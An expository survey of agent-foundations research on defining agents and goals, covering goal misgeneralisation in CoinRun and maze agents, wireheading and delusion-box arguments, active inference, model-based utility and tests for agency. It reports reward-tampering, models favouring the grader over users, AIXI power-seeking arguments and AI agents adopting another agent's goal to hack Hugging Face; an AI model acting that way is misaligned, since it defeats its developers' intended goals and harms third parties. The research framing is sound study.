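# Specifying an AI's goals through formal theories of agency and abstraction

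## What the question asks

Agent foundations is a branch of AI-safety research that looks for exact definitions of words such as "agent", "goal" and "concept". Researchers hope to apply these definitions to real AI systems, so that they could work out what a trained system pursues, describe it in words people understand, and change it if it is wrong. Developers have no general method for this today. They score a system's behaviour during training, adjust the system until the scores are high, and test it in the situations they think of. This process produces some goal or mixture of goals, and developers learn what it is mostly by watching how the system behaves.

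### A mouse in a maze

A robot mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese illustrates most of the vocabulary. At each step the mouse gets an observation, such as a picture from its camera, and takes an action (up, down, left or right). Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on its history, which is everything it has seen and done so far. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians new to the field, Levine (2026) writes the policy as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after the history h. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and the result depends on the network's adjustable values, called weights. A network that solves simple cartoon mazes can have several million weights.

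The camera does not show what lies behind the next wall, so the mouse may not see the cheese until the last moment. Yet the cheese's position explains what the camera will show when the mouse turns the right corner. That position is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe.

A world model is a system's account of how the world works, including how its own actions change it. Levine builds it from two parts: the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world, and the probability of each next state after the system acts. In the mouse's world model, a yellow patch in the picture might mean cheese ahead, and a step into a wall might leave the mouse where it was. The variables that a world model uses (walls, positions, cheese) make up its ontology. A good goal does not help if the world model is false. In Levine's example,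 a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so the drone leaves the pizza in traffic. A policy may also work without any obvious world model. For example, a mouse can get through many mazes by keeping its right paw on the wall.

### What reward does to a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a number called a reward to score the system's actions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes much like this one, with a reward of +1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other step to discourage delay.

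Such a mouse starts out wandering. When it happens on the cheese, the training algorithm changes the weights so that the steps it has just taken become more likely in similar situations. In the simplest textbook version, the change to the weights after action a is

η · G · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here G is the total reward that followed the action, η is a small fixed number, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. After a few million steps, the mouse goes straight to the cheese.

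Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier that sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces a step, and the mouse need never perceive it. Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, concluded in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. A true reward optimiser, in his sense, would reliably take reward without cheese over cheese without reward, and nothing in the formula implies that training produces one. Training reinforces whatever computation led to the rewarded step, which might be "head for the yellow thing". Levine likewise argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a system trained on a reward often does not adopt it as its utility function (a function that assigns each outcome a number, so that one can describe the system's choices as maximising the expected value).

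Turner's argument refutes the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it leaves open whether some training runs do produce them. It also shows that the reward doesn't fully determine the goal. Suppose that in every training maze the cheese is yellow and lies in the top right corner. A mouse that wants cheese, a mouse that wants yellow things and a mouse that wants to be in the corner all get the same reward, so the reward gives the training algorithm no basis for selecting one over another. If the cheese is moved, the mice will no longer all behave the same way.

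### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known case used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then put it in random places. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

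Langosco and colleagues adopted the name goal misgeneralisation for this failure, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguished it from the more familiar case in which a system stops doing anything sensible. It also differs from a badly chosen reward, since the reward in CoinRun was correctly given for the coin and nothing else.

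It was harder to establish what the agent had learnt to pursue, because its behaviour fitted both "run right" and "reach the wall". The training method had two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the experimenters examined them separately. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The designers had rewarded getting the coin, but the critic's estimates favoured the wall and the actor ran right, so anyone asking about the goal of such a system has to say which part they mean.

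Success rates can also mislead here, because an agent that runs right will bump into some coins by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. That rate is weak evidence that the agent had partly learnt the goal, since a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may merely have been better at staying alive.

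The mouse and the cheese come from the same study, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and to the corner divide, and the network reached the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese lay from the fork, predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. They concluded that the network had several goals and that its surroundings, above all how near the cheese was, determined which one was active.

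### How much variety it takes

The obvious remedy is to move the cheese during training, and it often works. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement in CoinRun when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

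There is no reason to expect 2 per cent to be enough elsewhere, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves. A level is distinguishing if a corner-seeking mouse can do badly on it when the reward is for reaching the cheese, and α is the share of such levels in training. If the total reward on every level lies between 0 and 1, a corner-seeking mouse loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within some margin ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, then training may return the corner-seeking mouse. The theorem does not establish how likely that is. In the experiments, ordinary training kept producing corner-seekers until about 10 per cent of the mazes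 had the cheese somewhere other than the corner. In a variant where the rival goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a countermeasure in which an adversary keeps picking the levels where the policy's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between the policy's score on a level and the best achievable score, so a corner-seeking mouse will meet more and more mazes with the cheese somewhere else. With ideal training, this provably works whatever levels the mouse meets later. With existing methods, it worked in the corner maze at 1 per cent, but in a harder game with keys and chests one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. The method also assumes that the designers can produce the distinguishing levels and score them correctly. Both are easy in a maze. For a system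 that works in the open world, the second assumption comes close to assuming that the designers can already say what they want in every strange case.

Brown and Young instead asked whether one can predict an agent's goal from its training. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never met. In 89.73 per cent of the pairs held back for the test, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. Shape influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the reverse in a maze agent that had learnt to seek a yellow line. When offered a yellow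 gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward did not determine the choice in either study, so the difference must come from the networks, the images or the course of training.

All these agents began with random weights and no notion of reward for training to reinforce. A language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning starts, which weakens the case for expecting it to care about something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the coin agent as a famous example of right outputs for wrong reasons, and ask whether language models act on what they think their grader wants. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the method. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research,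 trained models on synthetic documents that instilled either one belief about the grader's preferences or the opposite belief, then measured how much the models' behaviour differed. A model with no interest in graders should behave the same either way. Versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training tended to follow the grader over the user or the developer, and on some coding and alignment tasks this tendency grew during reinforcement learning. Sensitivity to a grader's wishes does not show that the model values approval for its own sake, since approval might be a means to something else. But the results are a reason to include reward among the things a trained system might pursue.

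### The argument in four premises

More varied training rules out some wrong goals, but only if somebody has thought of what to vary. The formal programme would address the goal directly. John Wentworth, one of its main figures, explained the motive in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. Biologists say that the bacterium E. coli gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions, yet their models of it are large systems of equations, and they have no way to get from the equations to a goal. Neural networks pose the same problem. Wentworth thinks that if people can intuitively understand these systems as agents, some mathematics must capture what they are understanding. That is a conjecture, and the argument built on it needs four things to be true.

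1. Whether a system is an agent can be defined. The definition should separate the mouse from a ball that happens to roll to the cheese. If no definition does this, "the system's goal" has no fixed meaning and there is nothing for the other premises to be about.
2. The agent's goal can be identified, from its behaviour or from its internals. Somebody should be able to tell the cheese-seeker from the corner-seeker before the cheese moves. If that is impossible, nobody can check what a system is after, or confirm that an attempt to change it has worked.
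3. The goal is stated in concepts that humans can translate. Wentworth notes that people care about things like trees and windows and hardly at all about quantum fields, so a human goal needs those larger concepts. If a network's concepts have no human counterpart, researchers might find the part of it that holds the goal and still not know what the goal is.
4. The right concept can be put in the goal's place (retargeting, in the field's term) and will stay there. If this fails, researchers could read a goal and raise the alarm, but they could not set one, or could not rely on it to last through further training.

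Researchers work on different parts of this question. Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents, a proposed condition for two minds to share a concept, and Sam Eisenstat has a related theory called condensation. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt ask what an agent's competence implies about its world model. Turner, Mini and colleagues have looked for goals inside trained networks. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what an agent is when it is part of the world it acts on.

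## What a goal can be defined over

Specifying a goal starts with deciding what it ranks. A mouse that "wants cheese" could be ranking the numbers its trainer sends, the readings of its own sensors, or states of the world as its world model describes them. Researchers have worked with four forms of goal, which can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards.

| Form of goal | What it ranks | A version for the mouse |
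|---|---|---|
| Reward to be maximised | Numbers that arrive from outside | Get the highest total from the trainer |
| Utility over observations | The agent's own sensor readings | 1 if the cheese detector is on, 0 if it is off |
| Utility over a world model | States of the world, as the model infers them | 1 if the mouse has cheese, 0 if it has none |
| Goal distribution over observations | Sensor readings, each with a target probability | Detector on with probability 0.9, off with probability 0.1 |

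The first row describes an agent that really does pursue reward. As the CoinRun agent showed, training with a reward need not produce one.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The classic argument for describing preferences with numbers comes from economics. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They made four assumptions about the agent's preferences.

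- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in its ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

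They proved that, for any such agent, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

Here L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery L, so each side is an expected utility.

The proof shows how to build u. Suppose the mouse can end up with a whole cheese, a crumb or nothing. We assign utility 1 to getting the cheese and 0 to getting nothing. By continuity, the mouse is indifferent between getting the crumb for sure and some chance of getting the cheese, with nothing otherwise. If that chance is 30 per cent, the crumb has utility 0.3. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So au + b represents the same preferences for any b and any a greater than 0, and no other function does.

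The theorem does not imply that u exists anywhere inside the agent, or that the agent wants to maximise it. It gives no way to compare one agent's utility with another's, since each has its own arbitrary scale. It also does not establish that real agents satisfy the axioms. Levine offers one reason to expect that they roughly will: an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may favour agents without such preferences. He also considers it a serious drawback that exact belief updates and a search through every possible future would take unlimited computing power.

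For the mouse, what matters most is that the theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes. "The detector is on" and "the mouse has cheese" are equally acceptable as outcomes, and a mouse can satisfy all four axioms with either. (With enough freedom in choosing the outcomes, one can fit a utility function to any behaviour at all.)

### A picture of cheese

Suppose the mouse has a detector that switches on when it touches cheese. It can fetch the cheese, which works with probability 0.8. Or it can cover the detector with a picture of cheese, which keeps the detector on permanently but leaves the mouse with no cheese.

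If the mouse's utility is 1 when the detector is on and 0 when it is off, fetching the cheese has an expected utility of 0.8 and using the picture has an expected utility of 1, so the mouse covers its detector with the picture. If the utility is instead 1 when the mouse has cheese according to its world model, fetching still scores 0.8, but using the picture scores 0 because the model correctly predicts that it brings no cheese, so the mouse fetches the cheese. In a maze with no pictures, the two mice would behave the same way.

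A goal defined over rewards has the same weakness. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learner, each thing the agent perceives consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. Even if a trainer computes the reward from facts about the cheese, the agent's goal is defined over the number it receives, so it has as much reason to interfere with the wire or the trainer as to fetch the cheese.

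Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau generalised this in 2011 with a "delusion box", which lets an agent pass its observations through any function it likes before it receives them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument for a reward-maximising agent. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists. Suppose the box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and without it the agent averages r, which is less than 1. Then using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where the second term generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.83 for r = 0.8. If the box is real, an agent that explores can come to assign it a probability higher than that.

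Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that tries to bring about a particular observation would also use the box, as would one that tries to predict its next observation correctly. Hibbard notes that these arguments, though formally written, are not complete proofs. The exception was a knowledge-seeking agent, which does not consistently choose the box, plausibly because it learns little from readings it has set itself. Researchers often call behaviour such as using the box wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

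### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, expresses a goal as a prediction. Levine compares it with expected utility maximisation. Both kinds of agent have a world model and a belief about the hidden state of the world. The utility maximiser updates its belief exactly, by Bayes's rule, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The active-inference agent uses the best approximation within a simpler family of beliefs. Instead of a utility function, it has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it prefers. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution lies almost entirely on a body temperature of 37°C. A lower temperature is surprising under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat when it is cold.

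Such an agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

Both sums run over time steps, x is the observation at a step and z is the hidden state. The quantity −log g(x) is the surprise of x measured against the goal, so the first term is small when the agent expects to see what it would like to see. The second term, the mutual information between z and x, is the amount the agent expects the observation to tell it about the hidden state. (Definitions vary in where the preference enters, but *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that this leaves the information term as it is.)

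The first term is an expected utility with its sign reversed. If u = Σ log g(x), summed over the time steps, then the policy that minimises the first term also maximises the expected value of u. Conversely, given a utility u(x) over finitely many observations, setting g(x) proportional to exp(u(x)) makes log g(x) equal to u(x) up to an added constant. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses this equivalence to compare active inference with reinforcement learning. By itself, then, the first term expresses a utility over observations and favours the picture just as strongly.

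The information term is new, but information is also useful to a utility maximiser. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a fork, and the mouse can look before it turns. Guessing gets the cheese half the time and looking first gets it every time, so the look is worth 0.5 to a mouse that plans to act on what it sees. A mouse that plans its whole route in advance, without allowing for what it might learn on the way, would give the look no value. Under the information term, the look is worth log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), without any planning. Levine calls the term a substitute for planning that takes less computation, and Wei proves a bound on how closely it makes up the difference between the unplanned and fully planned policies. The term can also give information too much weight, and Wei warns that an agent rewarded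 for information may be "distracted" from its task.

The balance depends on the scale of g, and lower totals are better. In the picture problem, suppose the hidden state is whether the mouse has cheese. After a fetch, the detector reveals this state exactly, which provides 0.50 nats of information when the probability of success is 0.8. A covered detector provides no information.

| Goal probability of "on" | Action | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
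|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Fetch | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | Picture | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | Fetch | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | Picture | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The mouse fetches if its goal is below about 0.92 and covers its detector if its goal is above that. Yet both goal distributions rank "on" above "off", and on the von Neumann–Morgenstern account, stretching the scale of a utility function doesn't change the choices. It does here because the information term has a fixed size. The mouse with the 0.90 goal even prefers a gamble between "on" and "off" to a certain "on". No utility function over the two readings that ranks "on" above "off" could produce this preference.

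Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, regard the fixed size as an advantage because designers do not have to tune it for each task. They study problems in which an agent can make several observations, each of which reduces its reward, before committing to an answer. They prove that minimising expected free energy in these problems amounts to ordinary planning with a bonus for information, whose weight is exactly 1 when information is measured in nats. This weight usually did well in their tests, but in one environment, where the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one, the agent gathered too much information and a weight of 0.5 earned more reward. Since they put the rewards in directly, the designer can still influence the balance between reward and information by choosing the size of the rewards.

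Setting g proportional to exp(βu) and increasing β makes the preferences dominate. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that in the limit, with exact beliefs and known dynamics, the standard scheme maximises reward one step ahead but not further, while a recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. With a utility of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the mouse switches to the picture when β passes 2.5. So the better active inference maximises a utility over observations, the more surely it ends up with the picture.

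The information term doesn't reliably make the mouse prefer real cheese at lower values of β either. The mouse fetches because it is unsure whether fetching will work. If it became so skilled that it always succeeded, it would learn nothing from fetching, the two options would have equal scores, and it would be indifferent between cheese and a picture of cheese. Defining its preferences over states of the world would help. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes a version that does this, which makes the goal one over the world model.

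### Goals about the world

Two proposals for getting away from reward appeared at about the same time. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that reinforcement learners would alter their surroundings to obtain reward whether or not they achieved what their designers intended. He proposed an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions and learns from experience how much weight each one deserves. It values a history h at

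Σ P(U | h) U(h)

where the sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool. Suppose the mouse gives a probability of 0.9 to "having cheese is what counts" and 0.1 to "the detector is what counts". Fetching scores 0.8 under both, while the picture scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second, for an average of 0.1. The mouse would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the detector was what counted before it chose the picture. But somebody still has to decide which experiences are evidence for which utility function, and an agent may be able to tamper with that evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an agent that deceives itself about the world from one that shifts the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy.

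Hibbard kept a single utility function and changed what it was about. His agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given the history h of its actions and observations and a preference for shorter models. It then works out how likely each sequence of hidden states z is under that model, and averages:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

For the mouse, this is the probability that it has cheese, given everything it has seen and done. Its actions must be included because a covered detector and real cheese produce the same reading, and the mouse can tell them apart afterwards only if its history includes covering the detector.

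Hibbard tested the idea on two small environments. In one, the agent's sensor shows a true-or-false variable that holds its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable's next value, and it can overwrite its own sensor. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. If it overwrites the sensor, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. More generally, Hibbard argues that such an agent needs accurate estimates of the world to score well, and that these require observations it hasn't tampered with.

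Hibbard supports this reasoning with two examples but gives no proof for a broad class of agents. He also observes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it has no reason to keep its sensors clear. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the utility function must not depend on the agent's self-deception. Otherwise, a utility function over states of the world can assign high utility to the deception. For example, a detector is an object in the world, so a good world model will include it. If the mouse's goal is for the detector to be on, that goal is defined over the world model, and the picture scores 1 again.

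The mouse might also rewrite its goal to one that a picture would satisfy. Hibbard proves that an agent will not do this if it judges the change by its present utility function, makes only changes that are strict improvements, and has a program that the environment can neither read nor alter. A mouse that wants cheese would reject the change because it would then be content with pictures instead. The proof applies to any utility function, so under the same conditions a reward maximiser would also keep pursuing reward.

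The distinction soon appeared in the literature on AI risk. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a philosophical paper on the values of advanced AI, sets reward maximisers aside, citing both Dewey and Hibbard, and considers only systems whose utility functions assign value to states of affairs.

### Utilities for a universal agent

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what happens to AIXI when an arbitrary utility function replaces the sum of rewards. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all the environments that a broad class of programs can describe, with more weight on simpler ones. Their version keeps these beliefs but assigns a utility to each complete history of actions and observations. Safety is one of their motives, and they cite an argument that AIXI would seek power to secure its reward, even at its creators'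 expense, no matter what rewards its creators chose. They suggest that alignment may require a utility function that the user can specify.

Some utility functions leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose the mouse can bite the cheese once, biting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never biting is worth 0. Whenever the mouse plans to bite, it would do better to wait one more step, so it has no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring continuity, which here means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the utility of a history. They show that a best policy then always exists, although no computer could run it exactly. Hibbard's goals meet this requirement if later steps count for steadily less, because each step's utility depends on a finite history.

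A goal defined over histories must also assign a value to histories that end. This applies to AIXI because some programs in its mixture stop producing observations, and no algorithm can remove them all. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on, always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 if the ending is treated as death, with no further reward.

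Wyeth and Hutter suggest another reading, in which the missing predictions represent ignorance about what comes next and the agent assumes the worst. The lowest reward in this example is 1 per step, so the agent assumes it will keep receiving at least that much. The risky policy is now worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice, although the rewards and probabilities have not changed.

The framework gives a designer great freedom in choosing the goal but little help in writing it down. The utility function still takes a record of actions and observations as its input, and the mathematics doesn't identify the records in which the mouse really has cheese.

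### What a goal about cheese takes for granted

The mouse with a goal about cheese did better than the mouse with a goal about its detector because we assumed that its world model had a variable for cheese and that its designer could name that variable.

According to Hibbard, designers can write the model and the goal together if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but cannot define such a goal if they know nothing about the environment. In the physical world, which falls in between, the agent first has to learn a model while a separate training goal drives it to explore. The designers have to supply a specification that will match something in that model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The specification might consist of text, pictures or recordings, and he assumes that some algorithm will match it to the right part of the model.

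In one of Hibbard's toy environments, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the learned model contains exactly one such variable. It would fail if there were none or several. A goal about cheese could fail in the same way. A model that predicts the camera picture square by square may not need a variable for cheese, while a very detailed one could have separate variables for cheddar, rind and plastic toy cheese, with nothing to show which of them the designer meant. He adds that the match between the specification and the model's variables may change as the agent keeps learning.

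Even with a correct match, errors in the model can misdirect the agent. If the mouse wrongly believed that covering its detector made cheese appear with probability 0.9, it would choose the picture over a 0.8 chance of fetching the cheese, and it would still be pursuing cheese. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later defence of model-based utility, accepts that errors in the model become errors in the utility function. It argues that an agent can only know the world through some model, so there is nothing better to define a goal over, and that a bad enough model would cause failures more obvious than wireheading. This reply is reasonable when designers can inspect and correct the agent's model. Hibbard's examples allow this because he wrote the environments himself, with a handful of true-or-false variables. A neural network's learned weights have no labels, so before anyone can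 give it a goal about cheese, they have to find out whether it represents cheese at all.

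## What makes a system an agent

A ball that rolls downhill to the cheese ends up where a cheese-seeking mouse would. One can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so being able to fit one to the mouse's behaviour does not distinguish it from the ball. Researchers have proposed several other tests for agency, and five systems show where these tests give different results: a falling stone, a thermostat, a table that lists a strong move for every chess position, the bacterium E. coli, and a language model that can use tools such as a web browser.

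*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which a thermostat arguably meets. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools, so it excludes the thermostat but also the mouse. The paper instead grades systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. These dimensions help to compare products, but one of them, goal-directed behaviour, is what premise 1 needs somebody to define.

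### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his test on how an observer can best predict a system. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three methods. From the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will do what its designer built it to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. If a hungry mouse has seen cheese on the left, the observer predicts that it will go left.

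Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He considers beliefs objective, but thinks an observer can detect them only by taking this stance and checking how well it predicts. An observer can therefore say that a mouse believes the cheese is on the left without finding that sentence in its head. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that if describing AI systems as agents is useful, that is at least good evidence that they are agents.

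Levine accepts that a calculator has no goals and that any goal belongs to the person who runs it. But he points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. And in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took on a goal from another AI agent, not from a person. The goal was to hack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The chess table passes Dennett's test easily. Nobody could memorise its entries, but anyone who plays chess can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. Dennett also applies the stance to thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". The test seems to need a further condition, because so many systems pass it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that talk of goals is worthwhile when no single mechanism explains the same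 range of behaviour. One switch explains everything a thermostat does, but an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no one chemical explanation covers just those cases.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting behaviour is different from explaining the mechanism that causes it. Dennett can accept this, since he never claimed to describe the mechanism. But anyone who wants to change the mouse's goal needs to know what in the mouse produces the behaviour. Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like parts is a separate question.

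### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y and compares two hypotheses. If the system is a device, some rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, its outputs are the best ones for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. With a prior probability of 1/2 for each hypothesis, Bayes's rule gives

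P(agent | x, y) = P(y | x, agent) / [P(y | x, agent) + P(y | x, device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules, so the observer cannot pick a goal after the fact just because it fits.

Suppose the mouse takes six steps along the only shortest path to the cheese, choosing among four directions at each step. The observer considers four equally likely goals, the cheese and three others that would have led the mouse elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues average over every possible rate of mistakes, which gives six correct steps in a row a probability of 1/7. The agent hypothesis therefore gives the path a probability of about 1/4 × 1/7, or 0.036.

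In this set-up, a device responds to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. The first time it meets a situation, each of the four responses has a probability of 1/4. The second time, the response it gave before has a probability of 2/5, because the observer has started to learn the rule. If the mouse meets three situations twice each on its path, and responds to each the same way both times, the path has a probability of (1/4 × 2/5)³, or 0.001, under the device hypothesis. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.036/0.037, or about 97 per cent.

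Orseau and colleagues tried the method by moving a triangle around a small grid with four balloons as the possible goals. In their results, surprise is again minus the natural logarithm of a probability, so the hypothesis with lower surprise explains the path better.

| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
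| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 0.999 |
| In circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Under 0.001 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Under 0.001 |
| At random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

A triangle that pursues a balloon clumsily still counts as an agent. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The surprise was 64.49 for a device and 92.14 for an agent with one fixed goal, so the device explanation fit better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change goals, the surprise for an agent fell to 30.30, and the same path became strong evidence of an agent.

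The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If these include every possible program, however slow, one of them will be a general planner that takes a goal and works out what to do. Any agent can then also be described as a device by adding a fixed-length description of the planner, which limits how strongly the agent hypothesis can be favoured. Penalising slow programs removes this limit but may make everything look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by doubling the penalty on complicated goals. They also mention that the observer's own knowledge could shape the prior. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a similar idea: a trained AI agent looks for other agents by checking which parts of its environment it can predict from variations on its own dynamics, though it might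 miss agents that work very differently.

Of the five systems, the stone is clearly a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper's closest example to the chess table is a network from the Go program AlphaGo that plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but its goal of winning at Go is simple to describe.

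To do the calculation properly, the observer must know the best action for every goal in every situation, which is feasible in a small grid but not in chess or Go. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for stopping the water, so the comparison may wrongly classify it as an agent. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learnt that its customers had become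 more sensitive to price.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3.

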